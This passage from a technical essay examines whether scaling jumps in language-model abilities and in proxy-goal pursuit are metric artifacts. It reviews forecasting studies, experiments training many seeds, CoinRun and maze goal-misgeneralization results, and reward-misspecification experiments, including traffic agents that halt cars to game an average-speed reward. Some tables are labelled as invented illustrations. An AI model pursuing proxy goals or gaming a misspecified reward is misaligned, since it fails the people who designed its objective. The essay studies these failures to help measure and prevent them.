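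The same approach could be used to check studies of misaligned behaviour in which a judge model scores each response from 1 to 10. A researcher who has kept the raw scores can move the cut-off from 7 to 5 or 9. If the average score changes steadily with model size, the apparent jump will usually move to a different model size. If the scores jumped, the jump will appear at the same size across a range of cut-offs. The check is impossible if the researcher saved only passes and fails. Schaeffer and colleagues had a similar difficulty with PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, whose outputs were private.

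### A smooth score can still be hard to predict

A continuous metric can make a sudden jump gradual and still leave a large model's score hard to predict from those of smaller models. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) found that the Brier score did little to restore predictability.

The researchers tested five families of language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured scale as training compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The Pythia and Cerebras-GPT families include models of many sizes, from 70 million to 13 billion parameters. The other three families mainly supplied snapshots of 7-billion-parameter models at successive points in training. For each question, the researchers calculated the correlation between score and compute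 across a family, then counted the questions with a correlation above 0.75.

On ARC Challenge, a benchmark of difficult science questions, about 90% of questions passed this mark when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Converting log-likelihoods to probabilities didn't change the rank correlations, because it leaves the models in the same order. Dividing by the total probability of the available options cut the share of questions that passed to about 40%. Switching from these normalized probabilities to the Brier score had little or no further effect, but switching to accuracy weakened the correlations again. Other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The full ordering of metrics, with log-likelihood the most predictable and accuracy the least, held in at least 82% of comparisons for each of the three types of correlation.

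Normalisation weakens the link because it makes the score depend on the wrong options as well. The probability of the correct option usually rises with compute, and the probabilities of the wrong ones tend to rise with it. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40% on a question with four choices. If the other three have 20% each, the model answers correctly. If one of them has the remaining 60%, the model answers wrongly, even though the correct option still has 40%.

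These shifts do not reliably average out over a benchmark. Moving probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct option, so a loss on one question need not come with a gain on another. The average probability of wrong options is therefore not much help to a forecaster, who would need a trend for each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether anyone can fit such trends accurately.

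However, a score can correlate weakly with compute and still be predictable. If all but the smallest of eight models of different sizes answer a question correctly, the pattern is perfectly regular, but the correlation between accuracy and size rank is only 0.58. Some of the drop at the last step therefore comes from scoring each question as 0 or 1.

That cannot explain the drop at normalisation, which is the stronger evidence. But some of that drop may come from questions where the balance between right and wrong options hardly changes, which makes it easy to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test any forecasts. They calculated correlations across each whole model family, without holding back the largest models to see whether the smaller ones predict their results.

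### The same problem in proxy log-odds

Proxy log-odds compare two specific actions, so they inherit the problem. The normalised probability of a correct answer equals

$$p_{\text{choices}}(\text{correct})=\sigma\!\left(\ln p_{\text{correct}}-\ln\sum_{j\neq\text{correct}}p_j\right),$$

which is the logistic function of the log-odds of the correct answer against all the wrong ones together. The logistic function keeps models in the same order, so these log-odds have the same rank correlation with compute as the normalised probability. On ARC Challenge, in other words, the log-odds tracked compute closely on only about 40% of questions. Extending this result to goals is an inference, since Schaeffer and colleagues studied right and wrong answers on capability benchmarks.

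An invented test item shows how the problem could arise. Both likelihoods below rise at every step.

| Relative size | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of proxy action | −8.7 | −7.8 | −6.2 | −5.6 | −3.9 | −3.5 |
| Log-likelihood of intended action | −9.0 | −7.6 | −6.4 | −5.3 | −4.3 | −3.4 |
| Proxy log-odds | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Normalised proxy probability | 57% | 45% | 55% | 43% | 60% | 48% |

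The log-likelihood of each action has a perfect rank correlation with model size, but the difference between the two has a rank correlation of about zero. A researcher who recorded only the more likely action would conclude that the model switches goals with every fourfold increase in size. Each log-likelihood rises by more than five units, perhaps because larger models are better at producing any sensible continuation. Subtracting one from the other removes this shared rise and leaves fluctuations of a few tenths, which are small compared with the rise in either log-likelihood.

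The difference between two log-likelihoods can be hard to forecast even when each follows a steady trend. Suppose the log-odds of the proxy action over the intended one start at −0.5, and each fourfold increase in model size adds 0.9 to the log-likelihood of the intended action and 1.1 to that of the proxy action. The log-odds then rise by 0.2 per step and reach zero at 32 times the starting size. If each slope has an independent error of 0.1, or about 10%, the difference between the slopes has an error of 0.14. Within one such error either way, the log-odds could reach zero after an eightfold increase in size or only after an increase of more than a hundred thousandfold.

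Log-odds also do not show which of the two likelihoods has changed. In each case below, they rise from −1 to 1.

| Change | Log-likelihood of proxy action | Log-likelihood of intended action | Probability of proxy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy action becomes more likely | −5 to −3 | stays at −4 | 0.7% to 5% |
| Intended action becomes less likely | stays at −5 | −4 to −6 | stays at 0.7% |
| Both become more likely, the proxy action faster | −5 to −1 | −4 to −2 | 0.7% to 37% |

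A developer should respond differently to each. If the intended action has become less likely while the proxy action has not changed, the developer should first find out what the model now does instead. If both have become more likely, the model may just have become more capable, and it now takes the proxy action in over a third of cases. Studies of scale should therefore report both log-likelihoods and their difference, so that a forecaster can extrapolate each one and see how uncertain the difference is.

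The problem shrinks when a test has many items. The mean log-odds equal the mean log-likelihood of the proxy actions minus that of the intended ones, so independent fluctuations cancel in a way that they do not for accuracy. Fluctuations with a standard deviation of 0.5 on single items have a standard deviation of 0.05 in the mean over 100 items. Shared fluctuations do not cancel, so if one model assigns higher probability to short answers, and the proxy answers are mostly shorter, its log-odds will shift across the whole test.

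Preferences between goals might change even less regularly with scale than answers to exam questions do. Language models train on text in which correct statements are generally more common than any particular error, so the log-odds of a correct answer should rise as models improve. In goal misgeneralization, the proxy and the intended goal earned the same reward during training, so the reward does not push the log-odds between them in either direction.

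### Forecasts of benchmark scores since 2025

Evidence is mixed on how well researchers can forecast benchmark scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether performance followed a simple function of the model's loss on general text. Performance did so on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, it fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, was very noisy or showed no trend.

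Lourie and colleagues also found that trends depended on the experimental set-up. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another that differed in details such as the number of answer options. Performance on BoolQ, a yes-or-no question set, seemed to have no trend in one set of experiments because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. For the same reason, proxy pursuit could misleadingly appear to have no trend across a few similar models.

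Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better forecasts by going straight from compute to accuracy. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted

$$-\ln Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where $C$ is training compute and $Q$ is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. This is the same type of curve that Schaeffer and colleagues had used for the probability of a single correct token, now applied to a whole benchmark. The fitted curves predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than any used in the fit. Over twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. It ranged from 0.5 points on the science questions of SciQ to 5.6 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K.

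Krajewski and colleagues also compared their direct curve with two-stage methods, which first predict a likelihood from compute and then convert it to accuracy. The direct curve had an average relative error of just under 2%, compared with more than 6% for the two-stage methods. The researchers attribute the difference to errors that compound between stages. However, the two-stage curves also fitted the smaller models less closely on average, so the shape of those curves may be partly responsible.

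Direct forecasts can succeed despite the weak correlations on single questions, because the average over a varied benchmark can rise gradually even when single answers flip. Krajewski and colleagues also kept the data, training recipe and ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, whereas the 39% figure comes from models that others had trained on several text collections.

The direct method has limited use for proxy pursuit. It fits only models that score at least five percentage points above chance, so it cannot help a developer whose small models never pursue the proxy. It also assumes that accuracy approaches 100% with enough compute, but a proxy-pursuit rate could level off at any value or fall.

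Two-stage forecasts sometimes succeed. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a forecast that uses compute to predict the likelihood of the correct answer on each of 17 tasks, then accuracy, and finally an overall score. For a model left out of the fit, the predicted score was 0.3837 and the actual score was 0.3865. However, a single success on an averaged score is weak evidence. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that learns from the accuracy histories and token-level losses of public models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves. A similar forecaster for proxy pursuit would need a large collection of such histories to learn from.

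Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, made fuller use of token probabilities. (Their "proxy metrics" predict performance and are unrelated to proxy goals.) They ran a model over a solution written by an expert and recorded statistics at each token, such as the probability of the expert's token and whether it was among the model's five most likely. They then fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter model and forecast its accuracy on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps.

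The method's average error was 0.024, compared with 0.059 for forecasts from general loss and 0.055 for forecasts from compute. But it was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA its error was 0.069, while the forecast from compute was almost exact. The experiment followed a single model through training, so it does not show that the method works across model sizes.

Patel and colleagues' approach is useful for studying rare behaviour because a model can assign high probability to the steps of a solution it could not have produced itself. Researchers could adapt it to goal misgeneralization by writing out one episode of proxy pursuit and one of intended behaviour, and tracking the probabilities a model assigns to the steps of each. They might see a trend while the rate of proxy pursuit was still zero.

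Predicting which of two training sets will give the better model may be easier than predicting the model's score. *DataDecide* (2025) covers models of up to one billion parameters trained on 25 collections of text. The ranking of the collections at 150 million parameters correctly predicted about 80% of pairwise comparisons at one billion. With continuous likelihood measures, experiments using 0.01% of the compute were more than 80% accurate on several benchmarks.

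On the same collections, Patel and colleagues exceeded 85% with about a tenth of that compute. Their best predictor was the share of expert tokens that ranked in the model's top five, weighted by how common each token is. This metric applies a cut-off at every token, but its average over a long text is still informative. The equivalent for goal misgeneralization would be predicting which of two training sets leads to more proxy pursuit in a large model. That may be all a developer needs to know to choose between them.

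Poorly tuned small models can distort any of these forecasts. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, conclude from earlier research that a careful choice of metric reduces irregular scaling but does not eliminate it. Their own experiments varied hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate. With only four configurations at each model size, they could see no scaling trend in the loss, and they needed 256 to fit one accurately. Small models were the most sensitive to these settings, so a bend in the proxy log-odds could come from poor tuning at the small end of the range.

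Post-training adds more variation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) deals with this by estimating a high quantile of models' post-training accuracy at a given level of pre-training compute. A developer worried about proxy pursuit would also want a high quantile, because the average could look acceptable even if some versions of a model often pursued the proxy.

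These forecasts all concern correct answers, so they don't show whether proxy pursuit is easier to predict directly or from its two likelihoods. A developer with a family of models can test this by holding out the largest, fitting trends to the proxy-pursuit rate and the two log-likelihoods across the others, and checking which approach better predicts the largest model's behaviour.

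## Training experiments in which jumps survive continuous metrics

Re-scoring can show that a particular jump depends on the metric, but not that every jump does. The best evidence for real jumps comes from experiments in which researchers trained the models themselves. Some language models stayed at chance on exam questions, even under continuous metrics, until their training loss fell to a certain level. When other researchers trained the same small networks hundreds of times, the models often split into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not.

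### A turning point at the same loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, nearly 200 in all, and tested the checkpoints on twelve benchmarks. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss, the points from all three models fell on the same curve, but on most benchmarks this did not happen when they plotted scores against compute.

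Scores rose steadily from the start on eight benchmarks. On the other four, they stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU (a collection of four-option exam questions), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and Chinese.

The researchers also scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. Both began to improve at the same loss as accuracy did.

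The Brier score needs care here because it can improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions. Du and colleagues' version adds up the squared errors over all four options. Suppose a model ignores the question and always gives probability $q_j$ to option $j$, while the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. Its expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[B]=1-2\cdot\tfrac14\sum_{j}q_j+\sum_{j}q_j^2=\tfrac12+\sum_{j}q_j^2 .$$

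This is lowest when every $q_j$ is one quarter, which gives 0.75. A model that always answers A scores 1.5, so it could halve its score just by giving every letter equal probability. The models' Brier scores fell before the loss reached 2.2, but they did not get below 0.75 until then.

Du and colleagues use the same baseline to reinterpret the LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had made jumps disappear. They suspect that those Brier scores were divided by the number of options. If so, guessing would score 0.25 on a two-option task and 0.16 on a five-option one, and only the largest LaMDA model would have done better than guessing. This would suggest that the smaller models lacked the ability, but it wouldn't show that the ability arrived abruptly, because comparing scores with the guessing level introduces another cut-off.

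### Bends and discontinuities

Du and colleagues define an emergent ability by a threshold in the loss $L$. With performance rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, it equals

$$\begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L<\eta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ rises as the loss falls. The definition allows two different shapes. If $f$ starts well above zero at the threshold $\eta$, performance is discontinuous. If $f$ starts at zero, the curve bends at $\eta$ but has no gap. The published curves look like the second case, since performance climbs gradually after the turning point.

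A bend at 25% is still harder to dismiss as an artifact of the metric than a jump in exact-match accuracy. Exact match compresses differences near zero, but a probability of 25% is well above zero. If the log-odds of the correct answer had risen by 0.5, the probability would have reached 35%, so a steady upward drift should have been visible during the plateau. This argument doesn't apply to the mathematics problems, where exact-match scores start near zero and the researchers tried no continuous alternative.

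During such a plateau, right and wrong answers may both be growing more likely. Du and colleagues cite a study by Xia and colleagues in which this happened for most of training, and right and wrong options separated only near the end. Proxy log-odds could behave the same way. They would stay near zero while the model could not tell which action serves which goal, and would show a preference only after it learned the distinction.

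A developer who extrapolated the flat part of the curve would forecast chance performance at every later stage. Du and colleagues also trained 28 models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed near chance on the four difficult benchmarks. But the turning point came at the same loss for every model size, so a developer could train a small model for long enough to estimate the loss at which a larger one would turn. Plotting performance against loss can therefore make the turning point partly predictable.

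Pretraining loss may be a poor variable for studying goal misgeneralization, because when two goals both fit the training data, a low loss does not show which one a model has learned. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey since revised, cites work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity, a measure derived from loss, but behaved very differently on later tasks when the data changed. Loss values also depend on the text and tokenizer, so the figure of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other model families.

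### The same network trained hundreds of times

Most studies of scale train one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead trained small transformers from many random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. One task was adding numbers written with their digits reversed. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. The researchers varied width and depth separately and trained 200 networks at each size.

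At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some networks adding the longer numbers well and others failing. The researchers trained 250 networks per size on a second task, counting from one number to another. Performance jumped at a certain size for one seed and rose almost in a straight line for another, although the data and training settings were the same. The initial weights a seed produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another, so reusing a seed at the next size does not continue the same experiment.

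Exact-match accuracy could have created the clusters, so the researchers needed a continuous score that was equally strict about errors anywhere in an answer. They took the largest loss on any token of the correct answer, averaged over the test set $X$:

$$\text{error}(f,X)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_{i}\,L\big(f(x_{0\ldots i-1}),x_i\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss on token $x_i$ when the network $f$ is given the correct preceding tokens. One badly predicted digit gives a high error, as with exact match. But if every token's loss changes slightly, the maximum also changes slightly. The networks still fell into two clusters under this score.

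The researchers also found two clusters in the lowest probability assigned to any token, but this is weaker evidence. Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1 even when the underlying log-odds do not. If the log-odds of 200 networks formed a single bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 4, about 58% of the networks would have a probability below 10% or above 90%, and the histogram would show two peaks. The losses of the same networks would have a single peak near zero and a long tail. Clusters in the loss are therefore harder to attribute to the scale of measurement. These clusters were clear for addition, but for counting the failing networks were more spread out.

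Zhao and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds per mixture. When 10% of the data were MMLU questions, the 500-million-parameter models split into a group with almost no correct answers and a group with at least 25% correct. The 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixture all scored around or above 25%. A statistical test also rejected a single peak in the distribution of the smaller models' loss ($p<0.001$), whereas their general training loss had a single smooth peak.

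The low group had failed to learn the multiple-choice format. A model that guesses a valid letter gets about a quarter of the questions right, so a score near zero means that the model was not giving valid answers. A distinguishing test would count such a model under "neither". This split is therefore good evidence of a jump in competence, but little evidence about preferences between goals. Resetting whole layers may also produce more variation than ordinary fine-tuning does.

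### What one run per size can hide

A mixture of two groups can produce either a smooth curve or a jump, depending on which statistic the researcher plots. Let $w(N)$ be the share of runs at size $N$ that end in the first group, and let $m_1(N)$ and $m_2(N)$ be the average scores within the groups. The overall average is

$$m(N)=w(N)\,m_1(N)+\big(1-w(N)\big)\,m_2(N).$$

If $w$ rises gradually, so does the average score, even when no single run has an intermediate score. The most common score jumps from one group to the other when the other group becomes more common. On the addition task, Zhao and colleagues found that the most common accuracy rose sharply at a certain network size, while the share of networks above 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those networks mostly rose gradually.

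Suppose every run of an invented model ends with proxy log-odds of exactly −5 or 5, and larger models are more likely to end at 5.

| Relative size | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs ending at 5 | 0% | 5% | 25% | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| Average log-odds over many runs | −5 | −4.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Most likely result with one run per size | −5 | −5 | −5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

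A researcher who trains one model per size has an 86% chance of seeing a single clean jump from −5 to 5. In the remaining cases the results go back and forth. The jump falls between the third and fourth sizes only about half the time, so a second laboratory repeating the study could easily find it elsewhere. Switching from greedy choice to log-odds does not help, because the log-odds jump too. Only more runs would reveal the gradual change in $w$, and a few may not be enough. With three runs, a researcher has about an even chance of missing an outcome that occurs 20% of the time.

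Averaging over many runs can also hide differences between them. In this example, a quarter of the runs strongly favour the proxy and the rest strongly favour the intended goal, but the average of −2.5 could be read as a mild preference for the intended goal.

Changes in $w$ can also make larger models look worse. In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks became wider. Accuracy among the successful networks improved throughout, so the dip came from a change in how many networks succeeded. If a study finds more proxy pursuit in larger models, the cause could likewise be a higher chance of a bad run.

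Although some changes in these experiments were gradual, highly successful runs appeared suddenly when the networks reached three layers or two attention heads (components that relate tokens to one another) per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. This minimum was often well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher with one run per size would probably overestimate the capacity needed. Because layers come in whole numbers, researchers cannot test intermediate depths to check whether the change is truly discontinuous.

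It is unclear how common such splits are in large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who compared language models trained from different seeds and found that capabilities generally emerged at similar stages, although a few runs differed substantially. If most runs behave alike, a single run is usually informative, but researchers can't use it to estimate how often unusual runs occur.

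### Two rules that fit the same training data

Zhao and colleagues' last experiment comes closest to goal misgeneralization. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit either of two rules. The hierarchical rule, which is correct for English, moves the main auxiliary verb to the front. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into the same question. They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

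Sentences of the second kind work like distinguishing tests, with the hierarchical rule as the intended one and the linear rule as the proxy. A model scores 100% on them if it always applies the hierarchical rule and 0% if it always applies the linear rule. The training data also included statements to copy, which the researchers chose to favour one rule or the other. They trained 80 seeds at each depth with 90% of the copied statements favouring the hierarchical rule. The three-layer models' scores formed a single group around 70%. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some scored 0%.

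The deeper models applied a rule more consistently, but in some runs it was the wrong rule. A typical three-layer model made errors on about 30% of the test sentences, while the worst six-layer models failed on all of them. Even when every copied statement favoured the hierarchical rule, some runs still learned the linear one.

The same could happen with goals. If each run settles on either the intended goal or the proxy, scale may change how many runs settle on each without changing how strongly any finished model prefers its goal. If the preference is graded instead, all runs at a given size should have similar log-odds, which should shift together gradually as size grows. A developer can extrapolate the log-odds from small models in the graded case, but in the split case has to extrapolate the share of runs that settle on the proxy. The developer must also test each finished model in the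 split case, because a clean result for one run is weak evidence about the next.

The grammar experiment is only an analogue of goal misgeneralization, because it concerns a rule for rearranging words, not a goal that an agent pursues over many steps. Accuracy also cannot distinguish use of the linear rule from other errors, and the three-layer models may have lacked the capacity to apply either rule consistently. The researchers did not check whether a little tuning would teach the hierarchical rule to the models that had missed it, which Shah and colleagues' definition would require.

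No published experiment appears to test the idea directly, though one may exist. A direct test would involve training many seeds at each of several model sizes, with a reward that can be earned equally well by pursuing either of two goals, and reporting the full distribution of proxy log-odds. The amount of compute would be manageable for small agents. Each addition network took up to six hours on a single graphics processor.

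### How surveys judge the dispute

Recent overviews disagree about how much the choice of metric explains sudden jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the metric explanation as a challenge to sudden emergence, contrasting jumps in accuracy with smooth trends in loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* accepts that explanation for only some cases. Berti and colleagues argue more forcefully that sharp transitions are not just artifacts. Besides the experiments above, they cite Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed synthetic biographies into web text and found abrupt changes in what models learned as model size or the share of biographies increased. The changes appeared in validation loss, a continuous measure.

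Berti and colleagues also criticise the argument that jumps are artifacts of the metric. They object that Schaeffer and colleagues' graph of GPT-3's arithmetic on a larger test set has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest. This is a fair objection to calling the jump an illusion, but the two largest models differ so much in size that the rise between them may still have been gradual. Berti and colleagues also object that Schaeffer and colleagues counted a BIG-Bench result as emergent only if its emergence score exceeded 100. Four models with accuracies of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would produce an emergence score of only 8.5.

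By contrast, the largest study in their survey, Sun and Wang (2025), found no sharp transition on any of its twelve benchmarks. It analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. Such a large sample guards against drawing conclusions from a few famous models. But it mixes many model families, and if each family jumped at a different size, the pooled curve would still be gradual.

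Part of the disagreement comes from treating sharpness and unpredictability as one claim. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) quotes a definition of emergence that includes both, and objects that they are features of emergent behaviour, not competing definitions of it. *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, discusses them separately. It reports that researchers are struggling to agree on metrics that show clear discontinuities, and says it is unsurprising that the abilities of such opaque systems are hard to predict.

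Gradual change and predictability don't always go together. A greedy score can flip abruptly yet predictably, while the Brier score changes gradually but did little to restore predictability in Schaeffer and colleagues' later work. Some sharp changes in ability are also partly predictable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method by Snell and colleagues (2024) that fine-tunes small models on a task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, they could predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times more compute.

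*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that researchers who try to forecast a jump with a smoother metric may identify the right metric only after they have seen the jump. In that case, the jump looks predictable only in hindsight. Some tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests, also have no obvious smooth alternative. The hindsight problem is especially serious for goal misgeneralization, because nobody can calculate proxy log-odds without first identifying the proxy. Langosco and colleagues could have tracked whether ever larger agents preferred the end of the level to the coin, but only if they already suspected that preference.

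## Reinforcement-learning agents scored by intended and proxy return

Once researchers have identified a proxy goal, they can count how often an agent pursues it. Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun with a network of fixed size. The main evidence of sudden jumps as agents get larger comes from a different kind of experiment, in which the reward itself was wrong.

### How often CoinRun agents miss the coin

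The only reward in CoinRun is 10 points for the coin, and reaching it ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained some agents with the coin always at the end of the level, and others with the coin at a random reachable spot in some share of the training levels. They counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, and proxy pursuit, in which it reached the end without getting the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced proxy pursuit, and higher shares reduced it further.

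The researchers counted capability failures on levels from the training mixture and proxy pursuit on the test levels. Because the two rates come from different sets of levels, comparing them can't separate competence from preference.

Even the agents that had never seen a misplaced coin missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have. They seem to have had a weak preference for the coin and a strong preference for moving right. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found no preference for the coin, since their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. They used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and either could explain the difference. Both agents could be described as mostly ignoring the coin, but that description doesn't record whether a trend starts from a weak preference or from complete indifference.

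Shah and colleagues scored their agents by average reward out of 10, over 1,000 episodes and ten random seeds. An average of 6.3 looks like a graded measure. But each episode pays either 10 or nothing, so

$$\text{average return}=10\times\frac{\text{episodes in which the agent got the coin}}{\text{all episodes}},$$

and 6.3 can only mean that the agents got the coin 63% of the time. Average return on a task with one coin is a pass-fail rate in different units. Many episodes make the rate precise, but they do not make it a continuous measure of preference, and it compresses differences near 0 and 10 as any rate does.

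Discounting, which makes later rewards worth less, barely changes this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues multiplied rewards in their mazes by 0.999 for every step of delay and ended episodes after 128 steps. A success was therefore worth between 0.88 and 1, and a failure was worth 0.

### Scoring by true and proxy return

A low return on distinguishing levels shows that an agent failed to achieve the intended goal, but not what it did instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also scored each agent on the proxy goal.

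Their agents controlled a mouse in small grid mazes. In one environment the mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner, and in another the cheese was usually on a dish. In a third, the mouse collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening the chests. The researchers varied the share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and included 0 and 100% for comparison.

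They also proved why rare distinguishing levels may fail to correct an agent. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and let $\Lambda$ be the training mixture. A policy that always pursues the proxy does as well as possible on the non-distinguishing levels and can lose at most 1 on each of the others, so

$$V^{R}(\pi_{\text{proxy}};\Lambda)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)-\alpha .$$

With $\alpha=1\%$, a policy that always heads for the corner loses at most one percentage point of return. The reward therefore does not rule out this policy if training stops within one percentage point of the optimum. The theorem shows that an agent can pursue the proxy, but it does not establish that this is likely.

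The proposed remedy trains on regret, the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the agent's own:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A second algorithm, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret and adds more of them to training. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it is elsewhere, so the adversary will add levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, even if no one has identified the proxy. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best true return on any mixture of levels.

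Standard training produced goal misgeneralization in the corner and key environments until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, while 1% was enough to prevent it in the dish environment. The 2% that sufficed in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. All the regret-based methods worked with 1% in the corner environment. The most advanced one, which edited levels and calculated the best achievable return exactly, performed well at every positive share tested. When it had to estimate the best return from past attempts instead, it did worse than standard training in the key environment. High returns rarely happen by chance there, so its regret estimates were misleading.

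Abdel Sadek and colleagues made two further checks to show that the low true returns came from a wrong goal. First, the agents earned high returns on non-distinguishing levels, except for agents that had never trained on such levels in the key environment. Second, proxy return was high on distinguishing levels where true return was low, although the researchers never used the proxy reward in training.

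Intended and proxy return are most informative together in the dish environment, because reaching either the cheese or the dish ends the episode. Without discounting, each return equals the share of episodes that end at the corresponding object, and the remaining episodes end at neither. Three invented agents illustrate what intended return alone would not reveal.

| Agent | True return | Proxy return | Neither | Proxy log-odds |
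|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually fetches the cheese | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −2.1 |
| Usually goes to the dish | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 2.1 |
| Usually wanders | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |

The last two agents have the same true return, but one strongly prefers the dish and the other shows no preference.

This calculation does not work in the corner environment, because reaching the corner does not end the episode. A mouse can visit the corner, go on to the cheese and score well on both returns. The order of the visits would show which goal it puts first, but the returns do not record the order. The key environment has no clean proxy return, so the researchers used the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. The distinguishing levels have only three chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys has collected some it cannot use.

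Walls can also block the mouse from reaching the cheese, so even an ideal agent would fall short of a full score of 1. This shortfall could be mistaken for incompetence. The highest return that agents reached after training only on distinguishing levels is therefore a better benchmark than 1.

An average can also hide where an agent fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested individual trained agents with the cheese at each of 122 positions in one maze. Some agents had blind spots, positions where they did badly.

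None of these experiments compared networks of different sizes. Shah and colleagues wrote that they hoped others would study how scale affects goal misgeneralization.

### Jumps with agent size under a wrong reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied agent size by changing the width and depth of the agents' networks, which altered the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment. They trained the agents on nine faulty rewards and then scored them on the reward the designers intended.

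These experiments study reward misspecification, not goal misgeneralization, because the agents trained only on the proxy reward.

| Environment | Fault in the training reward | True return falls with size | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
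| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic policy | Cost to health too small | No | No |
| Epidemic policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (an Atari game) | Too little weight on movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

In five of the nine cases, true return fell as agents grew. In four of those five, Pan and colleagues report a phase transition, by which they mean a size at which behaviour changes qualitatively and true return drops sharply.

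The clearest example is a motorway with a slip road. The designers want short commutes, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller agents merge their cars into the traffic, which slows the other cars a little. Larger agents stop their cars on the slip road, so the many cars on the motorway keep their speed. This raises the average speed, but the stopped cars never arrive and the average commute gets longer.

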